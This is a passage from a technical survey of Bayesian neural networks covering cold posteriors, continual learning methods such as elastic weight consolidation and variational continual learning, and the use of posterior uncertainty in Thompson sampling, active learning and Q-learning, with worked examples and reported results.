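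The need for a sharpened posterior is more worrying the further $T$ falls below 1. Wilson and Izmailov argue that every realistic model is somewhat misspecified, so it would be surprising if $T = 1$ were exactly optimal. That is a reasonable defence of $T = 0.8$, but $T = 0.001$ makes 50,000 photographs count as 50 million. Aitchison advises treating a need for so much tempering as a possible sign of trouble with the inference or the prior.

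The likely cause also affects which correction to use. If the likelihood understates the evidence in each label, tempering corrects the likelihood without changing the prior. If mean-field inference has made the predictions too uncertain, Odgers and colleagues prefer cooling. In their setting, the mean of the approximation is already correct, and cooling preserves it while tempering would shift it.

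*Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* analyzes sharpened posteriors with PAC-Bayes bounds instead of looking for the cause of their better predictions. A PAC-Bayes bound holds for any distribution over the parameters, so it does not single out $T = 1$. For simple Laplace approximations, a bound of this type tracked performance on unseen data, which suggests choosing the temperature by how well the resulting posterior predicts.

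In practice that means tuning $T$ on held-out data, which usually resemble the training data. In the two-weight example, this would give a $T$ near 0.53 and make the forecasts at $(1, 1)$ correct. But it would also reduce the variance at $(1, -1)$ from 0.2 to 0.105, when the exact value is 2. The held-out score would improve, but the posterior would be worse for someone who wanted it mainly as a warning about unfamiliar inputs.

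## Can a model keep learning by using its old posterior as the new prior?

The third benefit that advocates claim for Bayesian methods is learning in stages. Many systems receive data in batches and can't keep the earlier ones. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, give the example of a hospital that refines another hospital's diagnostic model but isn't allowed to see the patient records it was trained on. Bayes' rule suggests using the posterior from the old data as the prior for the new data. This loses no information if the inference is exact, and it gives the right answer if the process that generates the data stays the same. But inference in neural networks is always approximate, and the process that generates their data often changes.

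### Why the order of the data does not matter

Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be two datasets that arrive one after the other. If the parameters $w$ were known, $D_1$ would be no further help in predicting $D_2$, so the likelihood of both is a product:

$$p(w \mid D_1, D_2) \propto p(D_2 \mid w)\, p(D_1 \mid w)\, p(w) \propto p(D_2 \mid w)\, p(w \mid D_1)$$

The last expression is Bayes' rule for $D_2$ with $p(w \mid D_1)$ as the prior. The same step works for a third dataset and any later ones. The final posterior doesn't depend on the order of the datasets, because a product has the same value in any order.

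Suppose someone wants to estimate an unknown mean. The prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and each observation has normal noise of variance 1. The inverse of the variance, called the precision, then rises by 1 with each observation, and the new mean is the average of the old mean and the observation, weighted by precision. Observing 2 gives a posterior with mean 1 and variance 1/2. Observing 4 next gives

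$$\text{mean} = \frac{2 \times 1 + 1 \times 4}{3} = 2, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{3}$$

If the 4 comes first, the mean becomes 2 and the variance 1/2. Observing the 2 next leaves the mean unchanged and reduces the variance to 1/3.

Gradient training lacks this property. If one fits the mean to the first observation and then trains only on the second until the loss stops falling, the mean ends up at the second observation, which is 4 in one order and 2 in the other. Training carries over only the current setting, not how strongly the earlier data supported it. In a neural network this causes catastrophic forgetting, often soon after training on a new task begins. Farquhar (2022) remarks in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* that one should expect forgetting when optimising a different objective, and that it would be more surprising if a network remembered.

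### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, turned the recursion into a practical method called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). It has three steps:

1. Train the network on task A as usual, which gives the weights $\hat w$.
2. For each weight $i$, compute the Fisher information $F_i$, the average squared gradient of the log likelihood with respect to that weight. Near a minimum it measures how sharply the loss on task A rises as the weight moves.
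3. Train on task B with the loss

$$L(w) = L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\, (w_i - \hat w_i)^2$$

The penalty is minus the log of a normal prior centred on the old weights. This prior comes from a Laplace approximation that keeps one precision per weight and ignores correlations between weights. $\lambda$ sets the importance of the old task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect the method to work because a large network has many good weight settings for task B, so one of them probably lies close to $\hat w$.

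"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" tests elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on permuted MNIST, in which each task applies its own fixed shuffling of the pixels to the same handwritten digits. Plain gradient descent forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to every weight equally preserved the first task much better but left too little freedom to learn the second. EWC learned the second without forgetting the first. The paper also reports on agents trained on sets of ten Atari games, where matching human players on every game would score 10. Agents without EWC never scored above 1 because they never learned to play more than one game, while agents with EWC learned several. The Atari agents also had other help, including short-term stores of recent experience and a few weights reserved for each game.

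Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, found a mistake in the method's extension to three or more tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added a separate penalty for each finished task, centred on the weights the network had at the end of that task. The penalty for task A was active while the network learned task B, so the weights after B already reflect A, and keeping both penalties counts A's data twice.

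For example, suppose we estimate a single mean from three tasks of one observation each, 2, 4 and 6, with equal noise and a flat prior. The estimate after two tasks is 3. For the third task, separate penalties around 2 and 3 give $(2 + 3 + 6)/3 = 3.67$, as if the first observation counted one and a half times and the second only half. The correct recursion uses one penalty, centred on the latest estimate, with a precision equal to the sum of the first two tasks' precisions. It gives $(2 \times 3 + 6)/3 = 4$, the average of all three observations. It also needs the same amount of storage for any number of tasks. Huszár notes that tuning $\lambda$ separately for each task could hide the bias in experiments.

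### How an approximation error becomes part of the next prior

Even with the correction, EWC ignores correlations between weights. The linear model $y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, again with prior variance and noise variance 1, shows the problem. Task A has nine observations at the input $(1, 1)$, with a mean output of 2.11. The posterior mean is $(1, 1)$, and as before, the data constrain only the sum of the weights. Task B has nine observations at $(1, 0)$, with a mean output of 3. A good solution raises $w_1$ and lowers $w_2$, keeping their sum close to 2. The table compares three ways of learning task B after discarding the data from task A.

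| Method | Prediction at (1, 1) | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Before task B | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient descent on task B alone | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Prior without correlations | 2.95 | 1.95 |
| Exact posterior as prior | 2.17 | 2.65 |

Ignoring the correlation makes both predictions worse. The approximate prior keeps $w_1$ and $w_2$ near 1 separately, so it penalizes the change that task B needs and does not lower $w_2$ when $w_1$ rises. No value of $\lambda$ can correct this, because $w_2$ stays at 1. The prediction at $(1, 1)$ is therefore always 1 higher than at $(1, 0)$, whereas the observed value is almost 1 lower.

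The approximation error carries over to the next task. After task B, the approximate posterior predicts an output of 2.95 at $(1, 1)$ with a standard deviation of 0.39, so the exact answer of 2.17 is two standard deviations away. A third task would use this posterior as its prior, and the data that could have corrected it are gone. The error in a one-off approximation affects only the predictions, but in a sequence it also becomes part of the next prior and is treated as evidence from earlier tasks.

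Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, reduced this error by keeping the correlations within each layer in Kronecker-factored form. Their online Laplace method alternates two steps. It first finds the weights $\mu_{t+1}$ that best balance the new data against the current prior. It then adds the curvature $H_{t+1}$ of the new task's loss to the old precision:

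$$\Lambda_{t+1} = \Lambda_t + \lambda H_{t+1}(\mu_{t+1})$$

They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on 50 permuted versions of the digits, one after another. The average test accuracy stayed above 90 per cent, almost as high as for a network trained on all the data together. Leaving out the correlations mattered much more than using separate penalties instead of one. The method measures each task's curvature only once, at weights that later change, but recomputing it from the old data after every task made no significant difference.

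In exact inference $\lambda$ would be 1, and Ritter and colleagues point out that a best value far from 1 is a sign of a poor approximation. When the approximation included correlations between weights, the best value was 3, which counts every finished task three times. With $\lambda$ at 1 the network gradually forgot the first task, and at 100 it remembered that task but learned new ones poorly. When the approximation left out correlations, no value gave a good balance, just as in the example with two weights.

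### Variational continual learning

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Continual Learning*, used mean-field variational inference for the same recursion. When dataset $D_t$ arrives, training adjusts the means and variances to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q_t}\bigl[\log p(D_t \mid w)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\|\, q_{t-1})$$

This is the usual variational objective, except that the previous approximate posterior, $q_{t-1}$, replaces the prior. It penalizes changes to a weight heavily if the weight's variance under $q_{t-1}$ is small, and only a little if that variance is large.

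Nguyen and colleagues warn that errors from repeated approximations could accumulate and make the network forget. As a safeguard, they store a small sample of old examples, called a coreset, which later turned out to matter more than the recursion. The method leaves these examples out of the recursion, adds their likelihood just before making predictions, and then discards the resulting posterior. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) explains that this prevents any example from counting twice.

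### Why the usual tests are too easy

Farquhar and Gal call such methods "prior-focused", because the prior has to carry everything learned from earlier tasks. They set out five requirements for a fair test:

- Later tasks should resemble earlier ones enough to cause confusion.
- All tasks should share the same outputs.
- The network should not be told at test time which task an example comes from.
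- It should not retrain freely on old tasks.
- There should be more than two tasks.

They found no prior-focused method that had succeeded on a test with all five.

Permuted MNIST fails the first requirement. A newly shuffled digit looks like nothing the network has seen, so its early predictions are uncertain, with an average entropy of 0.45. On a more natural second task, the entropy was 0.003, so the network was almost certain of its wrong answers. Farquhar explains that confident mistakes produce large gradients, which outweigh the prior early in training and push the weights away from the region that suited the old task. Permuted MNIST avoids these mistakes, so forgetting is unusually easy to prevent.

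The more natural test, split MNIST, has five tasks: telling 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on. Most studies gave the network a separate set of outputs, or head, for each task and told it which one to use. A network that has just learned 6 and 7 might mistake a 1 for a 7, but it can't if the only permitted answers are 0 and 1. With separate heads, every method that Farquhar and Gal tested did well.

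With one shared head, variational continual learning and EWC both forgot the old tasks completely. They classified only the latest pair of digits correctly, so their accuracy fell to about 50 per cent after two tasks and 33 per cent after three. Adding a coreset of 40 examples per task greatly improved variational continual learning. But a version that kept the coreset and returned to the original prior before each task did about as well, so the inherited posterior seems to have contributed almost nothing.

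The recursion still holds with separate heads if the model includes the weights of every head, because its likelihood is still a product over tasks. Farquhar's further argument, that separate heads break the derivation because related tasks are not independent given the weights they share, therefore goes too far. The practical objection to separate heads is stronger, because someone who always knows the task could train a separate network for each one and would have nothing to forget.

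### Would a more accurate posterior prevent forgetting?

The crude approximations could have caused these failures. Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023) therefore tried Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*. They used five simple tasks, in each of which a network with ten units per hidden layer had to separate two classes of points in a plane. Sampling the posterior for all five tasks together gave perfect accuracy, so the network could solve them.

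A set of HMC samples can't serve as a prior because, as Duffield and colleagues note, the next update needs a probability density for any setting of the weights, not just the sampled ones. Kessler and colleagues fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the samples from each task and used it as the prior for the next task. They checked that the chains had converged and that draws from the mixture predicted the current task as well as the HMC samples did.

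The network still forgot, doing no better than variational continual learning with a shared head and clearly worse than the version with separate heads. Kessler and colleagues conclude that the variational method retained what it did because of the separate heads, not the posterior passed from task to task. They say HMC failed because the fitted density removed probability from weights that later tasks needed.

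A density that predicts well can still be a bad prior. Suppose one setting of the weights has posterior probability 0.999 and another has 0.001. An approximation that drops the second setting makes almost the same predictions. If the next dataset then favours the second setting by a million to one, the correct posterior odds are about 1,000 to 1 in its favour, but the approximation still gives it zero probability. A good prior for later tasks has to be accurate even where the current posterior is very low, and checking current predictions barely tests its accuracy there.

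Kessler and colleagues did not test exact sequential inference, since only the first task had an exact prior. The recursion might therefore still work with a perfect posterior. But if careful sampling and a flexible density fail to approximate the exact recursion in a network this small, a close approximation in a large one is unlikely.

### Replaying old data

Another approach, called replay, mixes the new data with some of the old data or with imitations of it generated by a second model. This is compatible with Bayes' rule because the posterior depends on the old data only through their likelihood, which replay estimates directly for any setting of the weights. EWC and its relatives instead rely on a summary made around earlier settings. On the shared-head digits, generative replay was the only method Farquhar and Gal tested that performed almost perfectly. It was also slower, with no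 configuration that ran fast, but variational continual learning was not accurate in any configuration.

Kessler and colleagues compared several methods on the digits and on small pictures of clothing, in five tasks with no task labels at test time. The table shows average accuracy across all five tasks after training on the last one. A model that had forgotten all the earlier tasks would score about 20 per cent.

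| Method | Stores examples | Digits (%) | Clothing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational continual learning | No | 33.0 | 32.8 |
| Variational continual learning with coreset | Yes | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| Separate heads, chosen by predictive entropy | No | 85.5 | 43.7 |
| Function-space variational inference | Yes | 92.9 | 80.6 |
| Class prototypes | Yes | 93.7 | 82.7 |

The two best methods store examples and do not rely on a posterior over the weights to remember old tasks. Function-space inference constrains the network's outputs on stored inputs. Kessler and colleagues' own prototype method uses an ordinary network to turn each image into a short list of numbers, and represents each class by a normal distribution over those lists. Bayes' rule gives a simple, exact update for the class means, but the network would forget old tasks without the 200 stored examples per task. On ten tasks drawn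 from CIFAR-100, the prototype method's accuracy was only 24 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for function-space inference.

Replay also did best in *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026), which studies networks that take a dataset as input and return an approximate posterior for a statistical model. For linear regression with five predictors, replay with one small stored dataset per task gave the most accurate posteriors on every task. EWC reduced forgetting but was only slightly better than a baseline trained on simulated data alone.

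Replay isn't always possible, because privacy law may forbid keeping even a few old records, and a generative model trained on them may reveal their contents. Without replay, the fair comparison for prior-focused methods is ordinary training on the new data, and they can do much better than that when the tasks conflict less than the digit tasks do.

### Llama 2 on successive books

Duffield and colleagues tested such a case with Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a large model and trains small added matrices, in the last attention layer only, which left 200,000 weights to train. They trained the model on one book after another, holding out the last 15 per cent of each for testing. After each book they computed a Laplace approximation from the Fisher information and used it as the prior for the next, with the single penalty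 that Huszár recommended. They describe a setup with 20 books but report test losses for four episodes of one book each.

Ordinary fine-tuning soon made the predictions for the first book worse. With the Laplace prior, the loss on the first book and the average loss over all the books used so far both stayed low during training on the three later books.

This is a more realistic test than permuted MNIST because the books resemble one another, the model predicts words from the same vocabulary throughout, and it isn't told which book a passage comes from. It is easier than split MNIST in one respect, because learning to predict a second novel doesn't require giving answers that are wrong for the first. The experiment shows that staying near the old weights helped. Because it didn't include replay or a penalty of equal strength on every weight, it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from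 the posterior's estimate of which weights mattered.

### When the task itself changes

Even exact updates can fail, because the recursion assumes that all the data come from the same parameters. Kessler and colleagues illustrate this by estimating a mean from 110 observations with a true mean of −1, followed by 110 with a true mean of +1. The estimate settles near −1, then drifts upwards and ends near 0, which is wrong for both tasks. With 20 observations from the first task and 200 from the second, it ends at about 0.8.

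The posterior also becomes very narrow around this compromise. With prior and noise variances of 1, its standard deviation after 220 observations is 0.067, so both true means lie about 15 standard deviations from the estimate. The estimate adapts slowly. The first observation after the change moves it 1/112 of the way towards that observation, and it reaches the midpoint between the old and new means after as many new observations as there were old ones.

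This happens because the order of the data doesn't affect the posterior, which is the same property that made the recursion attractive. The posterior therefore can't reflect that the earlier observations are out of date. The model treats −1 and +1 as noisy measurements of one fixed number, and under that assumption their average is the right estimate.

A sequence of different tasks need not cause this trouble. One function can classify all ten digits, so exact inference over a sufficiently flexible network could learn them in any order. The average becomes a problem when the same input should get different outputs at different times, as when a turbine's wind forecasts must change with the seasons. In practice, nobody can check in advance that one setting will suit every future task because, as Kessler and colleagues note, this would require data from all of them.

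Neural networks also lose the ability to learn as their variances shrink. Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025) show in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* that the variance of a weight in a mean-field network for images falls in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ updates. The variance determines how far new data can move the weight, so learning eventually almost stops. They call this catastrophic remembering. *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports that in networks whose weights can only be −1 or +1, the probability of each sign approaches 0 or 1 during a long stream of data, after which a weight almost never changes sign.

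### Models of change

One reply is to include change in the model, most simply by assuming that the true parameters drift a little between observations. This adds some variance to the posterior before each update. In the example with the two means, suppose the drift has variance 0.01 per step. The posterior variance then stops falling at about 0.095, and every observation moves the estimate by 9.5 per cent of the gap between them, however long the stream. After the switch from −1 to +1, the estimate passes zero after seven observations instead of 110. But it ends up at +1 and retains nothing about −1. Kessler and colleagues derive a similar drift model for the weights of a network and find that the new task still dominates when it has more data than the old one.

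A model has to represent both tasks to keep both answers. Kessler and colleagues suggest a mixture model with a separate mean for each task and a probability that each task is active. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used a related idea in their Atari agents, which treated the current game as a hidden state to infer and added a new state whenever a new model explained recent observations better than the existing ones. Telling the agents the true game improved their scores only modestly, so the inference worked fairly well.

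A rise in a network's uncertainty can also indicate that the data have changed. Farquhar and Gal measured epistemic uncertainty on each new batch while training with generative replay, and found that it rose sharply at the start of every task. A system could use such a rise to decide when to store a task or start a new component. This method would miss a change that gave familiar inputs new labels, because the network would remain confident about those inputs.

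### Forgetting on purpose

Bonnet and colleagues accept that a network of fixed size can't remember everything. Their method, Metaplasticity from Synaptic Uncertainty (MESU), aims for the posterior given only a window of recent datasets. When a new dataset arrives, it multiplies by the new likelihood and divides by that of the oldest:

$$p(w \mid D_{t-N}, \dots, D_t) \propto \frac{p(D_t \mid w)\; p(w \mid D_{t-N-1}, \dots, D_{t-1})}{p(D_{t-N-1} \mid w)}$$

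The oldest dataset is no longer available, so its likelihood has to be estimated. Bonnet and colleagues assume that every dataset in the window contributed equally and remove a fraction $1/N$ of the accumulated evidence at each step. They acknowledge that real tasks may violate this assumption. The resulting update for the mean $\mu$ of a weight with variance $\sigma^2$ is

$$\Delta\mu = -\sigma^2\, \frac{\partial C}{\partial \mu} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N \sigma^2_{\text{prior}}}\,(\mu_{\text{prior}} - \mu)$$

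where $C$ is the expected loss on the new data. The variance acts as a separate learning rate for each weight, and the second term slowly pulls the weight back towards the original prior. A matching rule stops the variance from shrinking to zero.

Observations lose weight gradually instead of dropping out of the window at a fixed age. With $N = 100$, an observation's weight falls by 1 per cent at each step, so 37 per cent of it remains after 100 steps. In the example with two means, the estimate would pass zero 51 observations after the switch. With $N = 10$, it would do so after seven observations, as in the drift model. Choosing $N$ therefore means guessing how quickly old data go out of date, and it involves the same trade-off between remembering and adapting.

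Bonnet and colleagues trained small networks, with 50 hidden units, on 200 permuted versions of the digits. MESU averaged 91.4 per cent accuracy on the recent tasks inside its memory window. A version of EWC with a running estimate of importance reached 88.5 per cent, and synaptic intelligence, another method that penalises changes to important weights, reached 87.0 per cent. Unlike MESU, both need a signal when one task ends and the next begins. By the end, a Bayesian method without forgetting reached only about 70 per cent on newly learned tasks.

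Forgetting also kept the uncertainty useful. After 1,000 passes over the ordinary digits, MESU could still separate them almost perfectly from unfamiliar images, while the Bayesian method without forgetting had lost much of this ability. Part of that failure comes from treating every pass as new data. This counts each image 1,000 times, rather than once as Bayes' rule requires, and makes the posterior far too narrow even if nothing in the world has changed.

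In a test on photographs, MESU outperformed EWC and synaptic intelligence over 11 tasks. Its lead grew when Bonnet and colleagues split each task into 16 pieces and interleaved them, because the other two methods depend on clear boundaries between tasks. However, this test gave each task its own output head, and the 200-task comparison used permuted digits, so both comparisons have the weaknesses that Farquhar and Gal described.

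A smaller experiment with animal photographs is more convincing on this point. The network assigned photographs to five families, such as felines, and each of four successive tasks introduced a new species in every family while keeping the same outputs. After three tasks, MESU still classified 93 per cent of the first task's photographs correctly, compared with 72 per cent for ordinary training. It also correctly classified 74 per cent of photographs of the fourth task's species before training on them, compared with 65 per cent. The comparison included neither EWC nor replay, so it shows an advantage only over a network with no protection against forgetting. Bonnet and colleagues suggest adding a small store of old examples for systems that may need to recall what they have forgotten by design.

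## Does posterior uncertainty improve choices about what to try, label or refuse?

A calibrated probability is enough for some decisions, such as a single bet on whether a coin lands heads. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant when a decision is forced. But the source matters when the result of one choice can inform the next.

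Suppose a player scores a point for each head in ten tosses and can choose either of two coins before each toss. One coin is fair. The other always lands on the same side, but the player doesn't know which and considers both equally likely. The player therefore gives each coin a 0.5 probability of landing heads on the first toss. Staying with the fair coin scores 5 points on average. Starting with the one-sided coin scores 10 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the player switches to the fair coin and scores 4.5 on average, so the expected total is 7.25. The extra 2.25 points come from epistemic uncertainty that a single toss removes. A learner that stored only the number 0.5 for each coin would have no basis for choosing between them.

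### Thompson sampling

Statisticians call a repeated choice among options with unknown average rewards a bandit problem, after the slot machine. The learner sees only the reward of the option it picks. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, uses the posterior to decide when to experiment:

1. Draw one parameter setting at random from the posterior.
2. Pick the option that would be best if that setting were true.
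3. Observe the reward and update the posterior.

The learner therefore picks each option with the posterior probability that it is the best one.

Suppose option A has succeeded in 60 of 100 trials and option B in 1 of 2. With uniform priors, the posterior for A is a beta distribution with parameters 61 and 41 and mean 0.598. The posterior for B has parameters 2 and 2 and mean 0.5. A greedy learner chooses A, and since it never tries B, its estimate of B never changes. If the true success rates are 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, the learner gets about 100 fewer successes per 1,000 trials than it would by choosing B.

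Thompson sampling draws a success rate from each posterior and takes the option with the higher draw. Here it picks B with probability 0.356. If B then succeeds, its mean rises to 0.6, just above A's, and the probability of picking it again rises to 0.53. If B fails, that probability drops to 0.19. Thompson sampling therefore tries B less often as evidence against it accumulates.

Regret is the reward lost compared with always picking the best option. In simple bandits with an exact posterior, the regret of Thompson sampling grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials, which is the slowest growth possible. But Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) point out in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* that Thompson sampling never picks an option that cannot be the best, even if trying it would reveal a lot about the others, and that it ignores how many trials remain. On the last trial, information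 has no further use, yet the method would still pick B 36 per cent of the time and lose 0.035 successes on average.

### Choosing which examples to label

In active learning, a model has many unlabelled examples and a person who can label a few of them. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, choose the example whose label should reduce the entropy of the posterior most:

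$$\mathrm{BALD}(x) = H[p(w \mid D)] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl[H[p(w \mid D, x, y)]\bigr]$$

The average is over the possible labels $y$, weighted by the model's prediction for $x$. Computing this directly would require a new posterior for each pair of candidate and label, so 1,000 images in ten classes would require 10,000 updates. It would also require computing the entropy of a distribution over millions of weights.

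Bayes' rule provides a shortcut, which *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) derives step by step. For any setting $w$,

$$\frac{p(w \mid D, x, y)}{p(w \mid D)} = \frac{p(y \mid x, w)}{p(y \mid x, D)}$$

Averaging the logarithm of the left side gives the expected drop in posterior entropy. Averaging the logarithm of the right side gives the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The score is therefore the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, and it can be computed for every candidate from the same posterior.

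The score is high where individual settings give confident but conflicting predictions, hence the name Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). As with the coins, an example on which two settings give 0.99 and 0.01 scores 0.92 bits, while one on which both give 0.5 scores zero, because its label would not favour either setting. Total entropy is the same for both examples. Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations in which choosing by total entropy kept selecting noisy examples.

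People usually label examples in batches, and scoring each example separately then wastes labels. Suppose the example that scored 0.92 appears twice in the collection. The separate scores add up to 1.84 bits, but the two labels together provide only 0.98, so the duplicate adds only 0.06. *BatchBALD* (2019) scores the batch jointly, which produced more varied batches and needed fewer labels than BALD. Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023), in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*, note that the computation required grows exponentially with batch size, since ten images in ten classes have ten billion possible label combinations. They propose an approximation for large batches that takes less computation.

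### Predicting several outcomes together

The duplicate example shows that decisions can depend on joint predictions, which give probabilities to combinations of outcomes. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how these differ from single predictions using the fair coin and the one-sided coin. The predictions for a single toss are identical. For two tosses, each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25 with the fair coin. With the one-sided coin, two heads and two tails each have a probability of 0.5, and a mixture has a probability of zero.

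*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a service that must recommend two of four films to a viewer who is equally likely to be either of two types. The goal is for the viewer to like at least one recommended film.

| Film | Type 1 likes it | Type 2 likes it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
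| 4 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Ranking the films by their averages selects films 3 and 4, and the viewer dislikes both with probability 0.135. Films 1 and 2 have lower averages, but every viewer almost certainly likes one of them.

Wen and colleagues also prove that accurate joint predictions are enough for good decisions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the joint prediction has an expected KL divergence of $d$ from the exact posterior's, choosing the action that prediction ranks best loses at most $\sqrt{2d}$ in expected reward, or 0.2 when $d$ is 0.02. This guarantee doesn't hold for predictions of one label at a time. According to *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), a model can have the lowest possible log loss on individual labels and still lead to decisions no better than random guesses.

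Osband and colleagues tested whether practical methods make good joint predictions. They generated two-class problems from random networks, trained each method on a limited sample, and measured how much its log loss exceeded that of the true probabilities, both for one label and for ten labels predicted together.

| Method | One label | Ten labels jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
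| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Mean-field (Bayes by Backprop) | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic gradient sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods barely differ on the usual measure, which scores predictions one label at a time. They can also be scored on how well they predict ten labels jointly. A single network treats the ten labels as independent, so its joint loss is roughly ten times its loss on one. Ensembles, dropout and mean-field inference had hardly any lower joint loss, which suggests that they captured little of what the labels have in common. Adding a different fixed random function to each ensemble member helped greatly, mostly when data were scarce. In a bandit problem, performance correlated strongly with the joint score but not significantly with the single-label score.

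The problems were small and artificial, and the networks that generated them matched the networks being trained, so the test did not cover misspecified models. It does show that a calibration test on single labels can miss the part of a posterior that matters for exploration.

### When the learner collects its own data

A learner in a bandit problem chooses the data it will learn from, so an error in its posterior can keep it from collecting the data that would correct the error. Riquelme and colleagues describe a learner that wrongly settles on one option and then collects plenty of data about that option and almost none about the rest. Its approximate posterior may closely match the exact posterior for the same data, even though its regret is already very high.

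Riquelme and colleagues compared many posterior approximations on bandit problems made from real datasets, in which each decision comes with a description of the case. The table gives the regret of several methods as a percentage of the regret from random choices, averaged over 50 runs. All the methods used settings that the researchers had guessed in advance.

| Method | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype |
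|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, greedy | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 |
| Mean-field (Bayes by Backprop) | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 5.6 | 2.4 | 30.7 |
| Exact posterior, linear model | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 |
| Exact posterior, last layer only | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 |

A posterior over the last layer alone did well throughout, because the network learned useful features while exact formulas supplied the uncertainty. Mean-field inference ranked in the bottom half overall. To find out why, Riquelme and colleagues applied it to a linear model, where a formula gives the best mean-field solution. That solution came fairly close to the exact posterior, but the training algorithm never matched it, even though longer training helped, so slow convergence did more harm than ignoring correlations between weights.

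The greedy network did respectably, which shows that some of these problems needed little deliberate exploration. Riquelme and colleagues therefore designed a problem that requires it. One option always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four usually give 1, but in a small region of cases one of them gives 50. On this problem, the last-layer posterior had almost ten times less regret than the greedy network and its variants with dropout or resampled data. These results are from 2018 and don't cover later approximations. Last-layer methods let the network learn the features and estimate uncertainty only in the final layer, which also makes them attractive for calibration.

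How an approximation drops correlations between weights also matters. In the linear model with two weights, the correct variance at the familiar input was 0.105, and mean-field inference gave 0.2. Keeping each weight's correct variance and deleting only the correlation gives 1.05, ten times the correct value. In the bandit simulations of Riquelme and colleagues, the mean-field version sometimes beat even the exact posterior, while the version that only deleted correlations explored far too much in high dimensions.

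### Small errors, unlimited regret

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, prove that even a small constant error in approximating the posterior can make a learner explore too little or too much. In either case, regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best option, can grow in proportion to the number of trials.

One problem is that an approximate posterior can cause too much exploration. Suppose the exact posterior puts all its probability on A being best, but the approximation still gives B a 5 per cent chance. The KL divergence from the exact choice probabilities to the approximate ones is only 0.05. If B's success rate is 0.1 lower than A's, the learner loses 0.005 successes per trial on average, or 5,000 in a million trials, and more data do not reduce the loss per trial.

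Approximation can also cause too little exploration. While B is probably better under the exact posterior, an approximation can give zero probability to A being better and still have a small KL divergence measured in the other direction, the one that variational inference minimises. The learner then picks only B. If B's rewards reveal nothing about which option is better, the exact posterior never moves towards A, so the same approximation stays within the permitted error forever.

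Thompson sampling can do worse when the posterior is too wide or too narrow, as a simulation by Phan and colleagues shows. Option 1 had a mean reward of 0.6 and option 2 of 0.5, but the prior means were 0.1 and 0.9. One version multiplied the posterior's standard deviations by 4.5, and another multiplied them by 0.3. Over 100 trials, both had more regret than exact Thompson sampling. The version with the wide posterior kept returning to option 2, and the one with the narrow posterior mostly stayed there.

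Occasional random choices can fix the under-exploration. Their probability may shrink towards zero, provided that their expected number grows without limit. A probability of $1/t$ on trial $t$ meets this condition and produces only about ten random choices in the first 10,000 trials. These choices make the exact posterior concentrate on the best option. An approximation must then concentrate there too if its error stays bounded when measured in the direction that variational inference uses. Random choices do not fix an approximation that keeps giving B its 5 per cent.

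These are worst cases, and Phan and colleagues stress that low regret remains possible. Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems*, present a method that can achieve it by picking the option whose posterior has the highest upper quantile. At the 95 per cent quantile, A (60 successes in 100) scores 0.68 and B (1 in 2) scores 0.86, so the method would try B. If the KL divergence stays bounded in both directions for every option, regret grows only a little faster than the square root of the number of trials, so the loss per trial shrinks to zero. Standard variational inference controls only one direction, which is not enough for this guarantee.

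### Colder posteriors in Q-learning

Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because actions also change the situation the learner faces next. In deep Q-learning, a network estimates the total future reward of each action. Training compares each estimate with the reward received plus the network's estimate for the next situation. The difference is called the temporal-difference error. A Bayesian version needs a likelihood for these errors, usually a normal distribution.

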